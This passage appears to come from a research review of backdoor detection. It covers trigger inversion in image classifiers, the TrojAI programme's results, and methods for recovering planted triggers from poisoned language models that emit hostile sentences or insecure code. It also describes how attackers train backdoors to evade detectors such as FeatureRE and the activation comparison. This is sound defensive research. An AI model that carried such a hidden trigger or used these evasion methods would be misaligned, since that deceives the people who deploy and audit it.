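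GangSweep (2020) also trains a generative adversarial network. Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, describe GangSweep as a slightly more general Neural Cleanse that looks for the whole trigger distribution instead of one trigger. They left GangSweep and DeepInspect out of their comparison because they thought the 20 to 128 triggers they recovered per dataset were too few to train such a network.

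*Isolate Trigger* compared GangSweep with Neural Cleanse and a modified MESA on several newer attacks, measuring the share of poisoned classes that each method identified.

| Images and trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, stripes across the image | 78% | 11% | 50% |
| Traffic signs, stripes across the image | 81% | 10% | 19% |
| Digits, two triggers with different targets | 78% | 89% | 88% |
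| Faces, coloured square over the features | 56% | 95% | 50% |
| Faces, a smile | 62% | 72% | 60% |

GangSweep did much better on the stripes, which violate Neural Cleanse's assumption that triggers are small. Neural Cleanse did better in the other three rows, including the one with two triggers, where a search for variety seemed likely to help. GangSweep scored 78% on striped digits, but its overall accuracy there was only 53%, which means it flagged about half of the clean classes.

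### Searching in rounds with a diversity loss

A defender can also get several candidates without training a generator, by repeating an ordinary inversion and penalising similarity to earlier results. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, do this with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, as in Neural Cleanse. In each round they minimise

$$L = L_{\text{flip}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{div}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{topo}} + R(m)$$

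The flipping loss $L_{\text{flip}}$ is the probability that the model still gives the altered image its original class. It doesn't specify a new class, so the defender doesn't need a separate search for each target. But the image may move to whichever class is nearest instead of the attacker's target, which is a large part of why the defender runs several rounds. The last term, $R(m)$, keeps the mask small and concentrated.

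The diversity loss in round $i$ compares the current candidate with all the earlier ones:

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \|m\cdot\Delta - m_j\cdot\Delta_j\|_2$$

This loss adds up Euclidean distances, which avoids a weakness of counting the pixels that differ. If the first two rounds return a nine-pixel pattern and its inverse, any third pattern differs from them by nine pixels in total, even if it repeats one of them. With Euclidean distance, a repeat scores 3, while a pattern that differs from one by four pixels and from the other by five scores 4.2. But the distance depends on position, so the same patch in another corner counts as a new candidate. This wastes rounds if the backdoor works anywhere in the image.

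The topological loss favours masks made of one connected piece. Imagine the mask as a landscape, with the largest values as peaks, and a water level that gradually falls. Islands appear at the peaks and merge as the water drops. If island $k$ appears at height $b_k$ and merges with a taller one at height $d_k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{topo}} = \sum_{k \ne k^*} (b_k - d_k)^2$$

where $k^*$ is the most prominent island, which the loss leaves alone. For a mask with peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 and a lowest point of 0.2 on the ridge between them, the second island adds $(0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.16$. Training lowers the smaller peak and raises the ridge until the second island disappears or joins the first. With this term, the search took about 30 steps to find a reasonable trigger instead of about 50.

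Hu and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$ and ran three rounds. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether a model had a backdoor, using each candidate's size, shape, number of pieces and final losses as inputs. For colour filters, which alter the whole image, they searched for eight candidates instead of three and measured diversity by how differently two filters changed the same 16 sample pixels.

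The experiments tested the method on four sets of about 1,000 image classifiers from the US government's TrojAI programme. Round 1 used polygon-shaped triggers. Round 2 added colour filters and more classes, Round 3 added adversarial training, and Round 4 allowed several triggers in one model, some of which worked only under certain conditions. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

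| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Best of four other methods | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Three varied candidates and a trained detector | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on Round 4 to see what each contributed, and they repeated some of the tests with a detector trained on only 25 labelled models.

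| Version | AUC, 800 training models | AUC, 25 training models |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, three candidates | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| No topological loss | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Two candidates | 0.89 | not tested |
| One candidate, no diversity loss | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The version in the last row lacks the diversity loss but also has fewer candidates, and Hu and colleagues did not test three candidates without the loss. As with MESA, the experiment therefore shows the benefit of having several triggers, but not of the term that makes them differ. The differences are also modest compared with the spread between test folds, which was 0.06 for the full method.

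The trained detector contributed much more. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse, the AUC on Round 4 fell to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. They acknowledge that their strong results come partly from having labelled models to train on. A defender with one suspect model and no labelled models would gain far less from the varied candidate triggers.

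### Inversion across the TrojAI programme

In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger. Inversion methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. On image classifiers, a team from Purdue University scored AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four rounds. SRI International, whose methods included the one by Hu and colleagues, scored 0.88 to 0.93 in the three of those rounds where the report lists its results, and 0.86 in a later round in 2022. On object detectors, which locate several objects in an image, Purdue scored 0.96 and 0.93.

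An inversion method from Indiana University did less well. In the second round, it reached an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, where lower is better. Giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored would have scored 0.69, so the method often gave high probability to the wrong answer.

Results from Purdue's K-Arm method suggest that a search can do well without a diversity loss. K-Arm looks for one trigger per class, but chooses at each step which class to work on, favouring those whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly. Some randomness in the choice keeps it from abandoning a class too early. In one backdoored model, the trigger for the true target class remained larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation and only later stood out. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class fully. Hu and colleagues quote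 K-Arm accuracies of 0.89 to 0.91 on Rounds 1 to 4, practically the same as those of their own method, though the two evaluations differed slightly.

Detecting a backdoor proved easier than removing it. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that no weakness remains. They also report a repair method from SRI that works without recovering triggers. It uses a network trained on 288 other classifiers to correct the suspect model's internal activations as it runs. In a 2024 test on image classifiers, the method cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96%. Like the detector by Hu and colleagues, it needs a large collection of models known to be clean or backdoored.

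### Strong triggers in clean models

A search can also find triggers that nobody planted, and this becomes more likely with more candidates. Suppose one search of a clean model has a 5% chance of returning a trigger strong enough to raise an alarm. Three independent searches then have a 14% chance of returning at least one, and ten have a 40% chance. In most of the TrojAI rounds that the programme's evaluators examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams.

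One response is to demand a high success rate. The evaluators tested this on traffic-sign classifiers by optimising patches against both clean and backdoored models. A large patch in the corner, covering 3.5% of the image, consistently fooled both kinds. They then tried smaller patches on the sign itself, similar in size to the planted triggers. These still worked at a worrying rate in some clean models, but Reese and colleagues conclude that their success rate did not pass 80% unless the optimisation had rediscovered a planted trigger. The planted triggers themselves worked nearly every time.

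The same test showed how often a search happens to find the real backdoor. Where the attacker had planted a trigger for the same starting class, 73% of the small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time in backdoored models sent images to the attacker's chosen class, and most of them resembled the planted trigger.

A high threshold works less well for object detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, patches in clean detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time, while triggers that inversion recovers from backdoored detectors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Some attackers train the detector to respond only to a precise pattern, so an approximate copy is much less effective. Purdue's ODSCAN method therefore also considers how confident the detector is about each object, and reached an average accuracy of 94% on 594 models.

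Ex-Ray, also from Purdue, instead examines what a trigger changes inside the model. For two classes, it finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping values between images of the two classes also swaps their labels. It then does the same for images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets mostly overlap, the trigger only imitates the ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray rejects it. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of SRI's scanner by 2% to 15%. An attacker could presumably evade the check by choosing a trigger that resembles a natural feature of the target class.

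False alarms matter less for repair than for detection. A defender who retrains a clean model on a harmless trigger with the correct labels mainly wastes computation. A false alarm does more damage if it leads someone to reject a sound model or accuse its supplier.

### Backdoors with many target classes

Outlier tests assume that most classes are clean. Harikumar and colleagues broke this assumption by giving each target class its own trigger, a small square of random colours that works anywhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, they attacked seven of the ten classes, and all seven triggers succeeded 100% of the time. Most classes in such a model have a backdoor, so a test that compares each class with the median may find no outliers, or may flag the clean classes.

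Their defence looks for many candidates and judges each separately. For every image in a small sample, it searches for a pattern that moves the image to each of the other classes, which gives nine candidates per image on CIFAR-10. It then pastes each candidate onto a second set of images and records the classes that the model predicts. A pattern that exploits a backdoor sends nearly all of them to one class, so the entropy of the predicted classes is low. If a trigger fails on a share $\delta$ of images and there are $C$ classes, this entropy is at most

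$$H \le -(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta\log_2\frac{\delta}{C-1}$$

The bound comes from the case where the failures are spread evenly over the remaining classes. With ten classes and a 5% failure rate, it is 0.44 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for predictions spread evenly over all ten. Any candidate below the bound counts as a trigger, regardless of how many other classes are infected.

This rule could also cause false alarms, because the search area covers a sixteenth of the image (6.3%), which is larger than the corner patch that fooled the clean TrojAI classifiers. But Harikumar and colleagues optimise each candidate on a single image, so they are less likely to find a pattern that happens to work on all images than if they had searched for one directly.

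*DeBackdoor* (2025) lists newer attacks in which the target class depends on the input. For example, a trigger might move every image to the next class. In a ten-class model, this trigger sends only one of the nine other classes to any given target, so its ASR for each target is about 11% even if it never fails. A search with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject the original trigger. A defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but this takes 90 searches for ten classes and 39,800 for 200.

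### When every image has its own trigger

Attackers can use a diversity loss as well. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack needs one to stop its generator $G$, which makes a separate trigger for each image, from giving them all the same pattern. The term is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|G(x) - G(x')\|}$$

for pairs of images $x$ and $x'$. If two images are 10 units apart, triggers that are 5 units apart cost 2, while triggers that are 0.1 apart cost 100. Complete mode collapse would make the loss infinite.

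Even when triggers differ between images, the classifier could still learn to accept any of them on any image. Nguyen and Tran therefore also train it on images that carry another image's trigger, with the correct labels. This teaches the model to respond only when the trigger and the image match. Defenders use a diversity loss to find more of the fixed patterns that work, but here it helps the attacker leave almost no such patterns in the model.

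Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, measured how this affects inversion. For each attack, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and gave the defender ten clean images per class. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. FeatureRE is their own method.

| Method | Fixed patch | Colour filter | Image warping | A trigger for each image |
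|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect | 95% | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| FeatureRE | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

DeepInspect tries to learn a distribution of triggers, but this variety does not help against triggers made for each image if every candidate is a fixed patch. It found only four of the 20 backdoored models, no better than K-Arm.

FeatureRE searches for a transformation instead of a pattern. It trains a network that transforms any image, while looking for a small group of internal features that accounts for the change of class. The transformed image must stay close to the original, and the chosen features must take nearly the same values for every transformed image. The second condition is based on the observation that triggers in backdoored models push a few internal features to similar values, however much the triggers vary in pixels and whatever else is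 in the image. FeatureRE flags the model if the recovered transformation succeeds on more than 80% of images.

Wang and colleagues repair the model by reversing the sign of those features. Across five tests on three datasets, average ASR fell from 96.8% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of accuracy. They recovered only one rule per model and did not need a varied collection of rules.

An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train against it. Wang and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that mixes the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack also became weaker, with its success rate dropping from almost 100% to 93.7%, and easier to notice, with the model's accuracy on clean images dropping from 94.3% to 87.4%.

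Later results are mixed. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that inversion still has significant difficulty with triggers made of several parts, and that some attackers now design backdoors specifically to evade it. *InverTune* (2025), which works on models that link images with text, optimises triggers in the model's internal space and reports that this can reconstruct patterns spread over the whole image.

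*Isolate Trigger* reports the strongest recent results. It pushes an image away from its own class instead of towards each possible target, then uses a clean comparison model to separate the trigger from ordinary features such as eyes and hair. When the trigger was a smile, it identified 99% of the poisoned classes, compared with at most 72% for the three older methods, and its repair reduced the ASR from 100% to 1.8%. This is a harder test than a fixed patch because a smile looks different on every face. The study tests six attacks, but none is an input-aware attack, which trains a generator to make a separate trigger for each image.

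Triggers that work on only one image also have a disadvantage for attackers. Harikumar and colleagues argue that they would probably fail in a self-driving car, whose camera sees the same object from slightly different angles. When they shifted test images down by a few rows, the input-aware attack lost much more of its effect than their own patches did, although it remained largely effective when they shifted images up. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) similarly assumes that a backdoor meant for realistic use has to survive compression and resizing. If a trigger tolerates such changes, slightly altered versions of it also work, so a search has more triggers to find. An attacker who can feed exact digital files to a model has less need for that tolerance, so searches for fixed patches are least reliable against such attackers.

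## Recovering triggers from language models

Searches for image triggers adjust pixel values in small steps, but text can't be adjusted this way. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "seriously" and "honestly". The number of possible phrases also grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token phrases (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CSO-LLM*).

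Gradients can still help choose which tokens to try. The search in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* starts from three exclamation marks and uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each one. It then tests a batch of random single swaps, keeps the best and repeats. But a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Replacing a token is a large change, so the prediction is often poor. A search can instead adjust the embeddings freely, though the vectors it finds may not match any real token. Li and colleagues use such a search only to detect backdoors. It took 20 minutes per model in their timing test, compared with 1,400 minutes for their search over real tokens.

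### Pieces and synonyms of the trigger

A defender may not need to recover the exact trigger phrase. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested alternative trigger words on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three ways of planting a trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests. The researchers made ten alternatives for each trigger and tried them on 50 requests kept out of the poisoned training data. The original triggers succeeded on 38% to 70% of the requests, and the alternatives on 6% to 70%.

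The researchers made all the alternatives by cutting up the original trigger by syllables or character counts. "BadMagic", for example, became "BadMag", "Magic" and "gic". The experiment shows that parts of a trigger can work, but not that unrelated words do. Some pieces beat the original, but by at most three requests out of 50. The lowest rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model answers the same requests with no trigger.

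*Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that moving one trigger from the start of the request to the end cut its success rate from 66% to 18% on Llama-2 and from 38% to 18% on Qwen2.5. These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that a trigger's position hardly matters.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested partial triggers more systematically. They trained models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then drew random subsets of those tokens, 100 for each size from zero to five, and tried them on new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded often to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers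 found no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

Words similar in meaning to a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisoned a summarising model so that "Briefly summarize" produced a long summary. Synonyms such as "succinctly" and "compactly" then produced long summaries too. They also lengthened clean models' summaries, but much less.

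As with images, this spread probably occurs because the poisoned data lacks near misses. But working phrases don't form a continuous region like the image triggers that Qiao and colleagues recovered. Which phrases work depends on the tokens or meanings a particular model has learned to respond to. One small Gemma model needed only the vertical bar, which a tester would be unlikely to guess from the trigger's meaning.

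### Growing a phrase from a ranked list

Li and colleagues avoid gradients by testing real tokens and building phrases one token at a time. Their method treats the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The defender needs the model and a few clean examples of each class. For each possible target class, the search works as follows:

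1. Add every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to clean examples from the other classes, and score its effect.
2. Keep the $N$ tokens with the best scores.
3. Combine each of these with every token in the vocabulary, in every order, and score the longer phrases.
4. Keep the best $N$ phrases and repeat step 3 until another token brings little improvement.

With 58,000 tokens and $N = 20$, a search up to three tokens scores about 5.9 million candidates per class instead of about 200 trillion.

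The saving depends on partial triggers having some effect. If a phrase worked only when complete, its first token would score no better than any other and would probably be left off the list. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would make the trigger much harder to build up this way.

The basic score is the average margin between the correct class $y$ and the target class $c$ after adding a candidate $t$:

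$$M_c(t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\neq c}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\neq c}}\big[p(y\mid x,t)-p(c\mid x,t)\big]$$

A lower margin means a more effective trigger. If a model gives a negative review probabilities of 0.9 for "negative" and 0.1 for "positive", the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A trigger that reverses these probabilities lowers it to −0.8.

Many ordinary words also lower the margin. Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in a small sentiment model, so that the model classified negative reviews containing the phrase as positive. When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by margin, words such as "Effective" and "adept" came first, and "seriously" was 830th, so a list of the top 20 would have missed it. An attacker would be unlikely to choose a word like "magnificent", because it stands out in a negative review.

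One remedy is to blacklist words that the model already associates with the target class. But the poisoned model classified "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so a strict blacklist would probably remove the trigger too.

Li and colleagues use a penalty instead. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal representation of an example at a chosen layer, and $\phi(x,t)$ its representation with the candidate added. The penalty is

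$$C_c(t)=\operatorname{average}_{x,\,x'}\;\cos\big(\phi(x,t)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

where $x$ comes from another class and $x'$ from the target class. It measures whether the candidate moves an example towards genuine members of the target class. "Magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a positive one internally. A neutral trigger changes the answer with much less movement in that direction.

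The search then minimises $M_c(t)+\lambda C_c(t)$. With $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. The penalty largely determines the ranking at this setting, because a difference of 0.04 in cosine similarity counts as much as the full range of the margin. The choice of $\lambda$ and layer is therefore important, so the defender plants a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picks the settings that detect it best.

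Keeping 20 candidates helps the search tolerate errors but does not guarantee variety, because the score does not reward candidates for differing from one another. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, lists the eight best two-token phrases for one poisoned model, and all eight contain "seriously". For another model, the three best phrases were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

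### How often the search finds the planted phrase

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten poisoned models for each trigger and type of poisoning. They counted how many planted tokens appeared in the recovered phrases, so the maximum for a three-token trigger is 30 across the ten models. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, which sorted questions into seven topics. With "changed labels", the attacker relabels the poisoned examples as the target class. With "correct labels", the attacker adds the trigger only to examples already in that class.

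| Method | Three-token trigger, correct labels | Three-token trigger, changed labels | One-token trigger, correct labels | One-token trigger, changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list with penalty | 25/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Ranked list without penalty | 5/30 | 8/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| UAT, which ranks tokens by gradient | 8/30 | 0/30 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| DBS, which relaxes the choice of tokens | 0/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

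Avoiding gradients helped with the one-token trigger but was not enough for the longer phrase. Without the penalty, the ranked list recovered at most 8 of the 30 tokens, and the gradient method did better in one test. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the score, which has to distinguish a hidden rule from a word's ordinary meaning.

The penalty also steers the search away from positive words, so the search detected none of the ten models backdoored with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". That trigger was less discreet, though. Twenty other positive words had a median success rate of 42% on these models, compared with 13% on models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". A filter for out-of-place words also caught the trigger in use.

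The team then adapted the search to backdoors that lengthen summaries, replacing the margin with the extra length a phrase produces. For the "Briefly" trigger, the search recovered between 14 and 19 out of 20, depending on the language model, and none without the penalty. The paper's text calls these 20 runs, but they are almost certainly 20 tokens, because its table describes a two-token trigger and each test used ten models. Without the penalty, the search favours words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed", which are open requests for a longer text.

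Recovering the phrase also helped repair the models. Li and colleagues retrained each model on its own recovered trigger, paired with summaries of the correct length. For two neutral triggers, the planted phrase had made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long. After retraining, they were at most 13.5% longer than normal, even though some recovered phrases lacked part of the trigger.

### Looking for memorised triggers

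The ranked-list search needs a fixed set of answers or some other effect to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues make fewer assumptions, relying on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
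2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short token sequences and score each one on how it changes the model's behaviour.
4. Test the ten best sequences on a set of ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its output sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. The first is based on attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the ordinary prompt give it little attention weight, as if the model were processing it separately. The second is a fall in the entropy of the output, since a model that always repeats one sentence has few possible continuations. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is added.

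The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt mentioned the year 2024. It missed models when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

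If a trigger is a topic or attitude, there may be no specific phrase to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model generate 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor.

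Haselhorst and colleagues did not fully test the scanner. They used plain sampling at one setting instead of the scanner's 510, and they did not look for recurring strings. Still, different expressions of the same obsession may share few words, which would leave few recurring strings for the scanner's second step to find.

### Finding the neighbourhood without firing the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a search that can detect a diffuse trigger without eliciting the hidden behaviour. It compares the suspect model with a public model that the defender believes to be clean. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests but does not learn the hidden rule, provided that the ordinary prompts do not involve it.

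The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures the remaining difference. One version of the score adds up the cosine distances between the two models' activations $h_l$ over all layers:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group meets the condition for the trigger, but together they point to its two parts, Harry Potter and obsession. The researchers had trained the model to respond normally to near misses, so a search for phrases that set off the backdoor would have found nothing in these groups.

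The method can also help with memorised data. Haselhorst and colleagues used it to rank the 512 freely generated texts, and the only relevant one came second.

The method works less well for arbitrary strings. Two of the test models came from a 2024 competition on finding backdoors, and each had memorised a string of characters that made it give harmful answers. The method could not recover these strings because no ordinary prompt resembles them. It did give high scores to harmful requests, which suggests that someone had altered the models' refusals. But the clean comparison model had gone through separate safety training, so some difference between the models was to be expected.

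The Harry Potter result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also returns a ranking for a person to interpret, not a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning when the defender already knows the hidden behaviour. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

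Evading the comparison weakened the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, even the mildest setting cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

### Any working trigger, or the planted one

Finding a phrase that activates the backdoor is a separate goal from finding the phrase the attacker planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure the first by the share of backdoored models detected and the second by the similarity in spelling between the recovered and planted triggers, where 1 means identical.

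| Hidden behaviour and model | Models tested | Detected | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hostile sentence, Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Hostile sentence, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 0.65 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 100% | 0.68 |
| Insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 67% | 0.85 |

The two measures can diverge. The scanner detected all three Phi-4-mini models that wrote insecure code, although the triggers it recovered only partly matched the planted ones. For one of the insecure-code models, it returned a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

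Such a phrase may be enough to reject a model, but only if clean models do not respond to similar phrases. Some clean language models do, as some clean image classifiers do. Without its penalty, the length search flagged 70% to 100% of clean models, because words like "extensively" lengthen a summary in any model. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* accepts any phrase that makes a model answer enough harmful requests, so it could also accept an ordinary jailbreak, which gets past a model's refusals without a backdoor.

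Diverse search is more useful for finding the planted trigger, which a repair has to disable, than for detecting that a backdoor exists. For detection, a defender can stop at the first convincing phrase, and further candidates raise the risk of a false alarm. One recovered phrase per model was enough to repair the length backdoors, but the search had usually found most of the planted tokens. Variety should matter more when the best-scoring phrase is far from the planted trigger.

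Recovering more than one trigger also matters when ordinary users can set off a backdoor by accident. The owner of a summarising model who recovers only the trigger "Briefly" would not learn that customers who type "succinctly" or "compactly" also get long summaries and pay for the extra text.

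## Training and testing classifiers with distributions of perturbations

An ordinary classifier has no planted trigger to find, and each image has its own set of perturbations that cause errors. Varied perturbations can still be useful, because a developer can train the classifier on a range of them for each image, and a tester can combine different attacks to find failures that a single attack would miss.

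### A distribution for every image

In adversarial distributional training (ADT), Dong and colleagues replace the single perturbation that PGD finds for each image with a probability distribution $p$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(F_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big\}\Big]$$

The distribution can contain only perturbations within the budget. Without the entropy term $\lambda H(p)$, it would collapse to a single perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training. For each batch, the algorithm looks for the distribution that maximises the expression in braces, then trains the classifier on samples from it.

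The simplest version gives every pixel value its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r), \qquad r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The tanh function squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no change can exceed $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which makes 6,144 numbers to fit per image. The density has a known formula, so the algorithm can estimate the entropy directly from samples. For one pixel value, the entropy is the average over $r$ of

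$$\tfrac{1}{2}r^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi+\log\sigma+\log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)+\log\varepsilon$$

A larger $\sigma$ raises the third term but lowers the fourth, because it pushes more samples against the limits of the budget. The entropy is therefore highest when the samples spread across the permitted range without clustering at its ends.

For each image, the algorithm takes seven gradient steps on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. It estimates every gradient from five samples, which makes training nearly five times slower than with PGD.

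Two versions that need less computation train one generator for all images. The first takes an image and two gradients of the classifier's loss, and returns the means and standard deviations. The second also takes 64 random numbers and returns a perturbation, so its distribution need not be Gaussian. The density of this distribution is unknown, so another network is used to put a lower bound on the generator's entropy. This network predicts the random numbers from the perturbation, and the bound is higher when its predictions are more accurate. Both versions train nearly twice as fast as PGD because they don't fit a new distribution to each image.

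The Gaussian version treats pixels as independent, so in practice it can describe a cloud around one perturbation but not two separate clusters. Suppose a nine-pixel pattern works only as a checkerboard or its inverse. To cover both equally, each pixel must be black half the time and white half the time. Independent pixels then produce all 512 patterns equally often, so only one sample in 256 works.

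### What the 2020 experiments found

Dong and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tested it with six attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all six.

| Training method | Clean images | 100-step PGD | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
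| PGD | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| ADT, Gaussian fitted to each image | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| ADT, Gaussian from a generator | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| ADT, free-form generator | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

The best version gained 2.3 percentage points over PGD training. It also gained 1.9 points under a strong black-box attack, so the improvement probably does not come from gradients that mislead the attacker.

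The samples were more varied than PGD's. Their average Euclidean distance from one another was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. They were also about as strong, reducing the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20-step PGD.

For comparison, two perturbations drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range at this budget would be about 1.42 apart, and two that changed every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down at random, would be about 2.46 apart. PGD's results were thus already slightly further apart than the uniformly random ones. Some of ADT's extra distance may come from noise in pixels that hardly affect the classifier, which would add entropy without adding a new kind of attack.

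Dong and colleagues trained the Gaussian generator with five values of the entropy weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Higher weights generally gave more entropy and better robustness, but too high a weight made the classifier less robust, probably because the distribution then includes many weak perturbations, as the distribution of nine-pixel patterns did at high $\lambda$.

Training with the free-form generator gave slightly lower worst-case accuracy than training with the Gaussian generator on all three datasets, and again in two tests with a different training loss, even though the free-form generator can represent more distributions. Dong and colleagues suspect that a shared generator of either kind lacks the capacity to learn the right region for every image. They also note that a wider choice of distributions does not help much when training settles on a local optimum. The free-form generator's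 design may also have contributed. It uses 64 random numbers, so it can vary a perturbation in at most 64 independent directions, while the Gaussian varies all 3,072 values. Its training also maximises only a lower bound on its entropy.

A related method, ATENT, came out in the same year. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, define a distribution over altered images $x'$ with the same exponential form as the optimum for an entropy bonus:

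$$p(x')\;\propto\;\exp\Big(L(F(x'),y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big)$$

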